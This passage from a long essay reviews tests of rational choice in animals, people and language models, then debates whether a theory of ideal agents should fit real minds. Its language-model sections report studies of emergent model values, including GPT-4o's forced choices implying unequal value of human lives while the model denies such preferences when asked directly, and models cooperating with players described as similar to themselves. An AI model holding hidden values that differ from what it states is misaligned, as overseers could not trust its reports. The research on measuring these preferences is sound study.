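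A pair of neurons called AWA, which respond to both trimethylthiazole and diacetyl, largely explains this. When the whole dish smelled moderately of diacetyl, trimethylthiazole repelled the worms instead of attracting them. A background of trimethylthiazole did not weaken their attraction to diacetyl. Mutant worms without the diacetyl receptor on these neurons stayed attracted to trimethylthiazole whatever the background. So diacetyl interferes with the response to trimethylthiazole, but not the other way round. When worms choose between the two, this gives diacetyl an advantage that it would not have if they judged each smell separately.

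A similar interaction produced another inconsistency, in which adding an unpopular third odour reversed the worms' preference between two others. When the third option was odourless, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When it was trimethylthiazole, about twice as many chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol, although only about 10% chose trimethylthiazole itself.

These results don't contradict the later study. A utility function gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. Tests with three options can show that this assumption fails, but Katzen and colleagues always offered the same two foods, so any influence of one on the other was already part of the curve they measured. Circular preferences were also rare, with only 3% of the 243 sets of three different substances that Iwanir and colleagues could classify with confidence being fully circular.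 "Worms maximise utility" is therefore a reasonable summary of how they divide their time between two particular foods, but it is false as a law about everything they approach.

One could remove the cycle, as with the traveller's tickets, by counting each smell as a different option depending on which smell it is paired with, but the resulting utility function couldn't predict the worms' choices between new pairs.

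### Mice and monkeys

Mice chose consistently when they had to compare only one quantity. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017) tested 15 mice in cages with four water dispensers. In one experiment the dispensers gave between 0 and 22 microlitres of water, and in the other they gave a fixed amount with a probability between 0 and 80%. The mice visited the dispensers hundreds of times a night. Their preferences showed no cycles, and adding a poor third option did not significantly change their preference between the better two.

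This was a fairly easy test, since an animal that tends to choose more water over less will have no cycles. Rivalan and colleagues also counted the mice as consistent unless they found a statistically significant violation, and with 15 animals, small inconsistencies might not reach significance. They report that, with one exception, all earlier violations in animals involved options that differed in two or more ways, such as the size of a reward and the delay before it.

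Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys*, tested whether capuchins value foods consistently. They offered five monkeys different amounts of three foods and measured how much of one food was worth a unit of another. In one session, a piece of food A was worth 0.9 pieces of B, and a piece of B was worth 2.4 of C. If these values were consistent, a piece of A would be worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 pieces of C, and the measured value was 2.2. The values agreed, within statistical error, in 23 of 24 sessions. The capuchins then chose between tokens that they could exchange for the foods. The values agreed in all 12 sessions in which they could be measured. In 13 others, a monkey always chose the same token from one of the pairs, so the relative value of those two tokens was unknown.

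Hunger can also make choices more consistent. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (Yamada, 2017) reports an experiment in which six marmosets repeatedly chose between pairs of five foods. If a monkey chose at random, 25% of triples would be cyclic, because two of the eight possible results of three choices form a cycle. The rate was 15.8% when the marmosets were full and 5.4% when they were hungry, close to the 4% that an earlier experiment had found in people. Yamada found no significant change in which foods each monkey liked, so hunger seems to have made their choices less random without changing their tastes. He also suggests that well-fed monkeys may explore more, in which case some of their inconsistent choices were useful.

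Macaques satisfy several but not all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021), four macaques chose between amounts of juice, after each had practised on more than 10,000 choices. Their preferences never formed a cycle in any of the 141 sets of three amounts. In 125 of the sets, they also preferred the largest amount to the smallest at least as strongly as they preferred the largest to the middle one or the middle one to the smallest. To test continuity, the researchers offered a choice between a medium amount for certain and a gamble between a large and a small amount. As the chance of the large amount rose, every monkey switched from the certain amount to the gamble, so at some chance in between, the monkey valued the two options equally.

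The monkeys' choices fit the independence axiom less well. According to *Risky choice*, three macaques seldom reversed a preference when the axiom predicted no change, but they often changed how strongly they preferred one gamble. These changes were about as frequent and as large as those reported in people. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) also found that monkeys and people made comparable choices in tests of the axiom. Monkeys' preferences can therefore be orderly enough to represent on a numerical scale of value even if the monkeys do not maximise expected utility.

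*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* also provides some evidence about the mechanism in monkeys. Two macaques chose between mixtures of two drinks. Signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, followed the animals' trade-offs between the drinks, so mixtures they liked equally produced similar signals. This is closer to a representation of utility than anything in the worm's AWC neurons, although a signal that matches value does not necessarily cause the choice.

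### Whether animals compare consequences

None of these tests shows that an animal imagines the consequences of each action, which is McCarthy's criterion for choice. He thought almost no animal behaviour met it. To test this claim, experimenters have to distinguish an animal that works out consequences from one that repeats whatever was rewarded before.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free food. Later, when the lever gave nothing, the first group pressed it less than the second. Pressing had never led to a food they disliked, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that the food was now bad. Adams reported the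 next year that the effect disappeared in rats that had earned 500 rewards instead of 100. McCarthy had said that practice replaces comparison with automatic reaction in people, and it seems to do the same in rats.

The lever experiment involves only one action, so it doesn't show that rats compare several, but recordings from their brains suggest that they may. Certain cells in the hippocampus are each active when a rat is in a particular place. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when a rat paused at a fork in a maze, cells for places ahead of it became active in sequence, first along one path and then along the other. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody later showed that temporarily silencing the hippocampus made rats worse at planning in a two-step task, which suggests that the region helps to produce plans.

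McCarthy proposed testing apes with an apparatus whose outcome they could work out by looking at it. Jürgen Döhl had already done something similar in the 1960s with a chimpanzee called Julia. She chose between two keys, each of which opened a transparent box containing the key to another box, and so on. One chain ended in food and the other in an empty box. Julia learned to choose the right first key in new arrangements, even when the food was five boxes away. She probably had to trace the chain, but she was only one animal and had been trained for a long time. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans took a suitable tool away with them and kept it to use hours later.

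These findings make McCarthy's claim look too strong, at least for rats and apes in unfamiliar situations. They also support his distinction between mechanisms, since a lightly trained rat and a heavily trained one may press the same lever for different reasons. Testing whether choices are consistent doesn't reveal which mechanism produced them. The worm satisfies GARP with choices it makes by bending its head, and an ape that worked out every consequence could still fail the test if it changed its mind about what it wanted.

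### How consistent people are

*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three goods at 50 different sets of prices. Twenty of them (13%) passed GARP over all 50 choices, which is far above chance because random choosers would almost never pass over so many budgets. The average efficiency index was 0.87.

Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) found similar results in a larger experiment, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 such choices and found an average index of 0.88. People with higher scores tended to live in wealthier households, even after allowing for income and education. The index therefore seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory, although the correlation doesn't show that consistency increases wealth.

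Results from shop purchases vary widely with how researchers process the data. Two earlier studies combined purchases by month and found average indices of 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless used the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households and found an average of 0.51. They conclude that households waste almost half of their everyday budget. They attribute the gap mainly to the number of observations, because they had about 129 shopping days per household and the earlier studies had at most 26 months.

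The lower figure can't be taken at face value, because on any given day a household buys only a few of the products it ever buys, and a product's price is recorded only when somebody buys it.

About 98% of the prices were therefore missing, and Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a price drawn at random from those they had observed for that product. If that price is wrong, a purchase can look wasteful when it wasn't.

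Needs also change from day to day. A household that runs out of bread on Monday, when milk is cheap, and of milk on Tuesday, when bread is cheap, can violate GARP without wasting anything. Crawford and Pless acknowledge that any violation could reflect either a failure to get the best value or a change in preferences, and that the choices alone are not enough to distinguish them. They prefer the first explanation because it can be measured using only prices and quantities. In support, they found that people who reported stress, anxiety or money worries had higher scores than others in similar circumstances, perhaps because they paid more attention to prices. Crawford and Pless argue that if the low scores came only from the method, scores would not vary with people's feelings. This is a fair reason to think that the index reflects something about the households, but it doesn't show that they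 wasted half the money.

A model that most people violate may still help predict their choices. Aguiar and Kashaev took Chronos-2, a general forecasting program from Amazon, and trained it further on 40,000 simulated consumers who all satisfied GARP. They then gave it the first 35 choices of each of the 154 real people and had it predict later ones. The extra training reduced its error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five, ten or fifteen. Some of this gain may come from learning that purchases have to add up to the budget, which is also true of inconsistent shoppers. Still, the result is evidence that an ideal agent can describe minds in the first of the three senses, by predicting new choices, even when most of the people fail the exact test.

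### A violation of expected utility

GARP asks only whether some utility function fits. Expected utility theory also requires people to weight utilities by probabilities, and they depart from this in a predictable way. The economist Maurice Allais described the pattern in 1953. In a version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), from *Prospect Theory*, 95 people made two hypothetical choices, with amounts in Israeli pounds:

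| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3,000 for certain (80% chose this) | 80% chance of 4,000 (20%) |
| Second choice | 25% chance of 3,000 (35%) | 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) |

Let winning nothing have a utility of 0. If someone prefers the safer option in the first choice, the utility of 3,000 must be more than 0.8 times the utility of 4,000. If they prefer the riskier option in the second, a quarter of the utility of 3,000 must be less than a fifth of the utility of 4,000. Multiplying both sides by four shows that the utility of 3,000 is less than 0.8 times the utility of 4,000, which contradicts the first choice. At least 45% of the participants must have made this pair of choices, since 80% took the safer option in the first choice and only 35% did in the second.

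The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so preferences should stay the same under the independence axiom. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people give certainty extra weight. *Risky choice* likewise found that a model in which monkeys distort probabilities explained their choices better than expected utility did.

### Rationality within limits

A common reply is that people do the best they can with limited time, memory and attention. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that economists should study decision-makers with these limits, and Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal agent is an exact version of the idea for machines. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply it to people in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), looking for the mental procedure that gives the best results after deducting for the time and effort it takes. On this view, a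 shopper who ignores a small price difference may be right to do so, because the saving isn't worth the effort of finding it.

A theory that explains mistakes by the effort of thinking can be tested if the theorist measures that effort separately, or changes it and predicts the effect beforehand. If the theorist can decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing the behaviour, any mistake can be explained by saying that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. The theory then rules nothing out, just as twitching can always be explained by inventing a utility function that favours it.

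In a 2018 experiment, Lieder and colleagues studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they start from. They tested the theory that people adjust their estimate step by step and stop when further steps aren't worth the time. If so, people should stop sooner when taking longer is penalised more, and later when errors are penalised more. The experiment varied both penalties, and the bias changed as predicted. This supports the theory for one kind of mistake, and a different result would have counted against it.

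Yamada's hungry marmosets and the anxious Danish shoppers also chose more consistently when a bad choice mattered more. But neither study was designed to test the theory, and both results have other explanations.

The Allais pattern is harder to explain by a lack of time, because each choice involves only a few numbers. Practice may reduce the pattern a little. *Risky choice* suggests that the macaques may have rarely reversed their preferences because they knew the gambles well, but smaller departures from independence remained after thousands of choices. A defender could answer that brains represent probabilities imprecisely to save effort, but would then need to measure that imprecision in another task and use it to predict the size of the departures.

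The worm has only 302 neurons and far less computing power than any shopper, but it can divide its time consistently between two foods by following a simple rule. The Danish households bought almost 500 different products a year, and no comparably simple rule guarantees consistency across so many. The amount of computation needed for consistent choices therefore depends on the problem as well as the brain. A low consistency score is evidence of limited computation only if the theorist can also show that a consistent method would have required more computation than its benefits justified.

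## Tests of preference and choice in language models

A language model is a program that takes in text, does a fixed calculation with billions of stored numbers called weights, and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling rule picks one, and the calculation repeats with that token added to the text. AIXI's formula makes it maximise reward, but developers don't write language models to maximise a utility function over outcomes. They train them to predict text and then to give responses that score well with human raters or automatic checks. These scores are for responses, not for states of the world, so nothing guarantees that a model's choices between, say, less poverty and a longer life will be consistent with one another. If they are, the theory of ideal agents applies to at least one kind of system that wasn't designed to fit it.

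Language models are also convenient to test. Each worm could face only one budget before it got full, but a model can answer thousands of questions, each without access to its earlier answers. But models are trained on large amounts of human writing, some of it about rational choice, and their answers to hypothetical questions usually have no consequences.

### Choosing between states of the world

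In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. The list contains almost 125,000 pairs, so they used a program to pick the most informative ones.

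They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because the answers vary, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, for example, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

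Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas coin tosses would produce 25%. More capable models also came closer to expected utility theory, in that the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent with scale. Those models are now old, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer ones on four topics, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices.

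A utility function therefore describes these answers well and predicts more answers of the same kind. But the test for cycles was fairly easy to pass. The outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so a model with only a rough sense of good and bad would rank most triples consistently. Cycles are likely only among outcomes of similar value, and three outcomes picked at random are seldom that close.

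When the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forbids a tie. As evidence, they report that averaging over both orders of the outcomes made the utilities fit much better. However, averaging would also improve the fit if the models were simply biased towards one letter, because the bias would cancel out.

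### Making an outcome better by degrees

Someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok should still prefer it if the hotel in Cardiff improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models follow this principle. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, giving it the example of a generator whose quality goes from poor to excellent. They left out statements that could change only in quantity, such as sums of money. People revised some of the resulting seven-step ladders, GPT-5.5 checked them all, and 100 of the 146 passed.

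Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. Each configuration compared all seven versions in every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per configuration, each showing how often the model chose each version over one fixed statement. A curve passes if this rate never falls as the version improves. On average 59.5% of curves passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could tell which version was better, but did not reliably choose better versions more often over a fixed statement.

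Six models took the test both with and without reasoning before each answer:

| Model | Curves that passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems to matter more than scale. This is clearly right within the GPT-5.4 family, where the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. In the other three models, reasoning either raised scores slightly or lowered them. The evidence against an effect of scale is broader. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning.

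Both findings about coherence can be true, because the experiments measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one ranking fits outcomes that are mostly far apart, while Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the ranking holds when outcomes are slightly improved, which is much harder. The effect of scale may differ for the same reason. The *Utility Engineering* models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and the smallest may have been poor at ranking even very different outcomes.

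The pass rate also makes the models look less coherent than they are. A curve has six steps and fails if the choice rate falls at any of them, so if falls were independent, a fall at 8% of steps would bring the pass rate down to about 60%. A fall also doesn't necessarily produce a cycle. A model that chooses one version over the fixed statement 95% of the time and a better version 90% of the time still prefers both to the fixed statement. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows such falls. A version whose average utility is 1 above that of the fixed statement wins 84% of the time if the two variances add up to 1, but a better version, 1.2 above, wins only 80% of the time if they add up to 2.

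The measure can also be too generous, because a flat curve passes. A model that rejects a statement no matter how good it becomes therefore gets the maximum score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its average curves were also notably flat.

A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text had the lowest score, 10.1%. The finished model scored 79.5% without reasoning, which suggests that much of the coherence comes from later training. The comparison isn't exact, because Ajayi and colleagues read the unfinished model's probabilities directly instead of counting 20 answers, so even a tiny fall in probability counted as a failure.

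### Consistency axioms in one-token choices

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk, and the model had to name its choice in a single token. They tested seven models with public weights and five proprietary ones, all without reasoning.

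A language model calculates a score *u*ᵢ for each possible token *i*. The token's probability is proportional to exp(*u*ᵢ/*τ*), where *τ* is a setting called temperature that controls how random the output is. Economists use the same formula for people whose choices combine a fixed utility with random noise. A model's answer to any single prompt therefore fits a utility function automatically, much as an observer could attribute beliefs and a goal to any toy frog. A more informative test is whether the same utilities fit across different prompts. Buchanan and Foster tested this with six axioms, using a score of 1 for perfect agreement.

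| Axiom | What the model should do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Name one of the options | 0.758 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a higher return with less risk | 1 for every model |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as an option gradually improves | 1 for every model |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles | 0.857 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Choose equally often between identical portfolios | 0 to 0.836 |
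| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two options when a clearly worse third is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models failed reflexivity because they favoured one label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm when the portfolios are identical. It could matter when they are only similar, since the label may determine which one the model chooses. The high scores for monotonicity, continuity and transitivity come from averaging over both orders of the options, but a model that advises an investor usually receives the options in only one order.

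The last axiom is the one that *C. elegans* violated when a third odour reversed its preference between two others. The lowest score on this axiom, 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. According to Buchanan and Foster, the third option mostly changed the strength of the models' preference between portfolios and seldom reversed it. This is a problem for measuring the strength of a preference, but a utility function that only ranks the options could still fit their choices.

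They also estimated each model's risk aversion, *β*. In their formula, a portfolio's utility is *μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²), where *μ* is the expected return and *σ* is the standard deviation, both in per cent. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For example, a safer portfolio might have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and a riskier one 15% and 35%. The formula gives them utilities of 8.5 and 10.5 for Qwen, which should therefore choose the riskier one. For Ministral, the utilities are 4.3 and −1.5, so it should choose the safer one.

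### Cooperating with a similar model

Language models that wrote programs for the prisoner's dilemma could read their opponent's code. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models much less information about the other player. They had nine models play the game once, told them how similar the other player was to them on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

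Every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time when similarity was not mentioned. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level, and GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels.

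The models' written reasoning suggests why the six switched. Many treated the score as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above ½. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to ¾. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the model's own payoff and very little mentioned the total for both players, so the models don't seem to have cooperated out of generosity. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, as causal decision theory recommends.

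This looks like evidential reasoning, which in an ideal agent would include checking whether the score is evidence of anything. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, and Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma usually identified the score as noise, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some samples when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

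Similarity scores based on the models' real answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, were low because the answers differed so much. With these scores the models nearly always defected and earned an average of 1.02. When they instead read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave higher scores, cooperated more and earned 1.62, although they were no more alike than before.

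### Training models towards the axioms

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalising violations of the axioms during training to make models more consistent. Because of representation theorems, the trainer can check a model's answers against each other without human labels and without deciding what the model should believe or want.

The simplest penalty applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 50%. By its own estimates, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't is worth 50 cents. Buying both at those prices would cost $1.10 and return $1 whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that such a guaranteed loss is possible exactly when the stated probabilities break the laws of probability. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar at stake, which here is 5 cents,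 because the model loses 10 cents on two $1 tickets. A second penalty uses the efficiency index to measure how far a model's purchases fall short of GARP. A third tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a set of bets.

Andrews reports no experiment of his own, but others have trained models towards particular preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, *β* = 0.0001 and *β* = 0.0045. On new portfolios, the estimated values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both versions had much less label bias than the original model. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

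Andrews stresses that a coherent model could still have terrible goals. It could also satisfy the axioms trivially. A model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods passes GARP at any prices without needing to compare anything. Training against the penalty could therefore produce a simple rule like the worm's head bends, unless other training signals prevented it.

If the proposal worked, the theory would fit these models because their developers had trained them to fit it. Their consistency would be evidence about the training method, but not about whether minds become consistent by themselves. It would be more informative if consistency spread to kinds of choice that were not part of the training. Researchers testing whether coherence emerges with scale would also need models not trained this way.

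### Preference, wording or persona

A language model's consistent answers could reflect a preference of its own, a character it is playing, or the way the questions are phrased. Researchers can test these explanations by fitting a utility function to the model's forced choices and using it, unchanged, to predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. If the preference belongs to the model, the predictions should hold across wordings, tasks and characters. If it belongs to a character, they should hold across wordings and tasks until the character changes. If it comes from the wording, they should fail when someone rephrases the questions.

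Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and put the questions after long passages of computer code. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals, so the broad ranking does not come from the wording. But because the outcomes differ so much, the correlation would stay high even if many close choices flipped. A better test would rephrase only the close choices and count the reversals, which Andrews would treat as violations and penalise.

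The type of question can matter more than its phrasing. GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly. More forced choices cannot show which answer better predicts what the model will do. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models how much a person would pay for various items. No single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers, although these were judgements about somebody else's preferences.

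*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that *Utility Engineering* measures what models say they prefer, and instead studies the choices they make between real tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences from games and from fifteen standard choice tests, and puts the estimates on the same scale so that researchers can compare them. It also estimates how often a model answers at random, so that random answers aren't mistaken for changes of preference.

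Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each politician's answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same weights can produce very different preferences depending on a name in the prompt. A good fit to the answers a model gives as its usual assistant character therefore doesn't show that it would keep those preferences when playing another character. Andrews accepts this limit and suggests testing consistency only within one role at a time.

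*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looked inside a model for the source of these preferences. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the default assistant's utilities. The same probe predicted the utilities of other characters, including an evil one that tended to like what the assistant disliked. Changing the activity along the probe's direction also shifted every character's choices. The model therefore seems to have a shared mechanism that represents how much the current character values an option. This is evidence for something like a utility inside the system, which neither consistent answers nor the worm's AWC neurons could provide. But the values change with the character, so predicting the model's choices from them also requires knowing which character it is playing.

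## Should a theory of ideal agents be expected to fit real minds?

When the theory of ideal agents misdescribes a shopper or a language model, theorists can correct the theory or conclude that minds aren't the kind of thing exact laws can describe. The choice experiments don't settle which response is right, because a good theory that needs corrections and a bad theory would both fit the results imperfectly. Much of the argument is therefore about which other sciences the study of agents will come to resemble.

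### Momentum or fitness

In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for a way of thinking that he often met among people worried about advanced AI, but did not share. He explained it by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and physicists can prove exact theorems about it. Fitness is just as useful a concept, but biologists cannot calculate it from a few simple traits, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be like momentum. They find it natural to think that there is one ideal decision theory, and that contradictory preferences are bad even if nobody can exploit them.

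Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, because human brains, animal brains and neural networks are all messy. He admitted that people cope with many problems evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest a simple general ability. But an animal can also thrive in an unfamiliar habitat, and this doesn't make its fitness any easier to calculate.

Ngo was especially worried about extrapolation. We predict each other's everyday behaviour fairly well by assuming consistent beliefs and goals, and might use the same assumption to predict a far more intelligent agent. This could be like relying on Newton's physics, which works well except in extreme cases, or like a caveman using his intuitions about falling rocks to reason about outer space. A friend told Ngo that accepting a contradiction in his moral preferences was like accepting that 51 is prime, and that a vastly more intelligent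 version of him could not think properly with such a contradiction. Ngo replied that there may be no single correct way to scale up a person's mind.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, answered that fitness has a good definition, the expected number of descendants, and that biologists study evolution with equations. She also argued that a simple theory can apply to messy things. Nobody expects a short formula for the coastline of Africa, because the formula would have to distinguish Africa from every other continent in the universe. The physics of planets can be much simpler and still explain which continents are possible and which are likely. Kosoy compared a human brain to Africa and intelligence in general to the physics of planets. She added that intelligence may be even more basic than physics, because agents need it to discover physics.

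Kosoy expected the theory to resemble complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the computation they require grows with their size. Complexity theory shows programmers which goals are unachievable, though it doesn't give them the best method for a particular machine. One critic objected that algorithms get more complicated as they get better. For example, the obvious way to multiply two *n* by *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Mathematicians have reduced the exponent to about 2.8 and then 2.4, with a more complicated method each time. Better ways of thinking might also become more complicated without limit. Kosoy replied that there should still be a theory of how intelligence depends on the length of a program and the computation it uses.

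This is a good defence of a general theory, but such a theory might reveal little about any particular mind, just as the physics of planets doesn't determine the shape of Africa's coastline. Kosoy accepts that theorists would have to add messier details about hardware, goals and surroundings. Her argument also assumes that "intelligence" names something as general as "planet", rather than a loose collection of abilities that evolution happened to assemble in a few species. Ngo doubted this, pointing out that most human reasoning links vague concepts and looks nothing like mathematics. Kosoy answered that a mathematical theory of reasoning need not appear in anyone's conscious thoughts. She is right about that, since cyclists stay upright without knowing the equations of balance.

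### How precise the theory has to be

Demski does the kind of research Ngo was criticising, but he agreed that rationality is probably closer to fitness than to momentum. He didn't think this mattered much. Biologists who noticed the similarities between species had good reason to want a theory that explained them, and evolution was worth discovering even though fitness is hard to calculate.

Rohin Shah replied that precision matters once people start to build on a theory. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the circuits that do the sum, because the answer is nearly always right. Engineers can therefore build many layers, from logic gates up to a search engine. Shah thought that an imprecise theory supports about one layer. For instance, the theory of evolution implies that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria, but that conclusion follows almost directly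 from the theory. A theory of ideal agents would first have to change how people do machine learning, and those changes would then have to produce safe AI systems. He expected the theory to be too imprecise to support both steps.

Another participant pointed out that people have founded governments and run companies on theories that are not at all precise, such as theories of liberty and management. Shah counted these as single layers. Demski answered that engineers in computer security need an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely, rather than an exact model of the attacker. Shah objected that the assumptions would have to be about the system that engineers actually build. FairBot illustrates both points, since its protection against exploitation depends on few assumptions, but one of them is about the computer that runs it.

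After this exchange, Ngo separated the question of how lawlike the best description of intelligence will be from the question of whether intelligence has a well-defined limit, "perfect rationality", that theorists can study. He kept the name "realism" for the belief that this limit exists. Someone can judge one person more intelligent than another without believing in perfect intelligence. Similarly, one organism can be fitter than another, but Ngo thought the idea of a perfectly fit organism made no sense. He wasn't sure that imagining creatures with endless lives and endless offspring would have helped anyone discover evolution, although Einstein learned a great deal by imagining extreme speeds.

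Demski answered that researchers like him had inherited perfect rationality from older decision theory and were trying to make it more realistic by asking what happens when agents have limited computing power or are part of the world they act on. Ngo replied that this won't make much progress if the starting point is incoherent. Theorems show that some ideals are better guides to limited agents than others. Two FairBots whose searches are limited but long enough cooperate just as unlimited ones do, so the ideal is a good guide to them. But the best policy for AIXI can change completely with the choice of universal machine, so there is no single perfect learner for real ones to approach.

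### Theory before experiments

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are, often with AI safety in mind. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends doing this work without experiments for now, and compares a request for experiments to asking why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and he thinks nobody should create one to study it, because they would be deadly by default. He also believes he already has enough facts, from decades of life and from talking to other researchers, but lacks an understanding of them.

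His model is computability theory, the study of what any computer can and cannot calculate. According to *Agent foundations*, Archimedes could not have worked it out, because nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. But people in Charles Babbage's time could have, long before anyone built an electronic computer.

In the longest reply, an anonymous commenter argued that people find out by experiment whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real. Human beings are intelligent and behave like agents some of the time, and researchers can easily question language models. If a theory has no implications for either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about later systems. Restricting the theory to agents above some threshold of intelligence may not help, because if even people fall below the threshold, the first powerful AI systems may too, and those systems matter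 most for safety.

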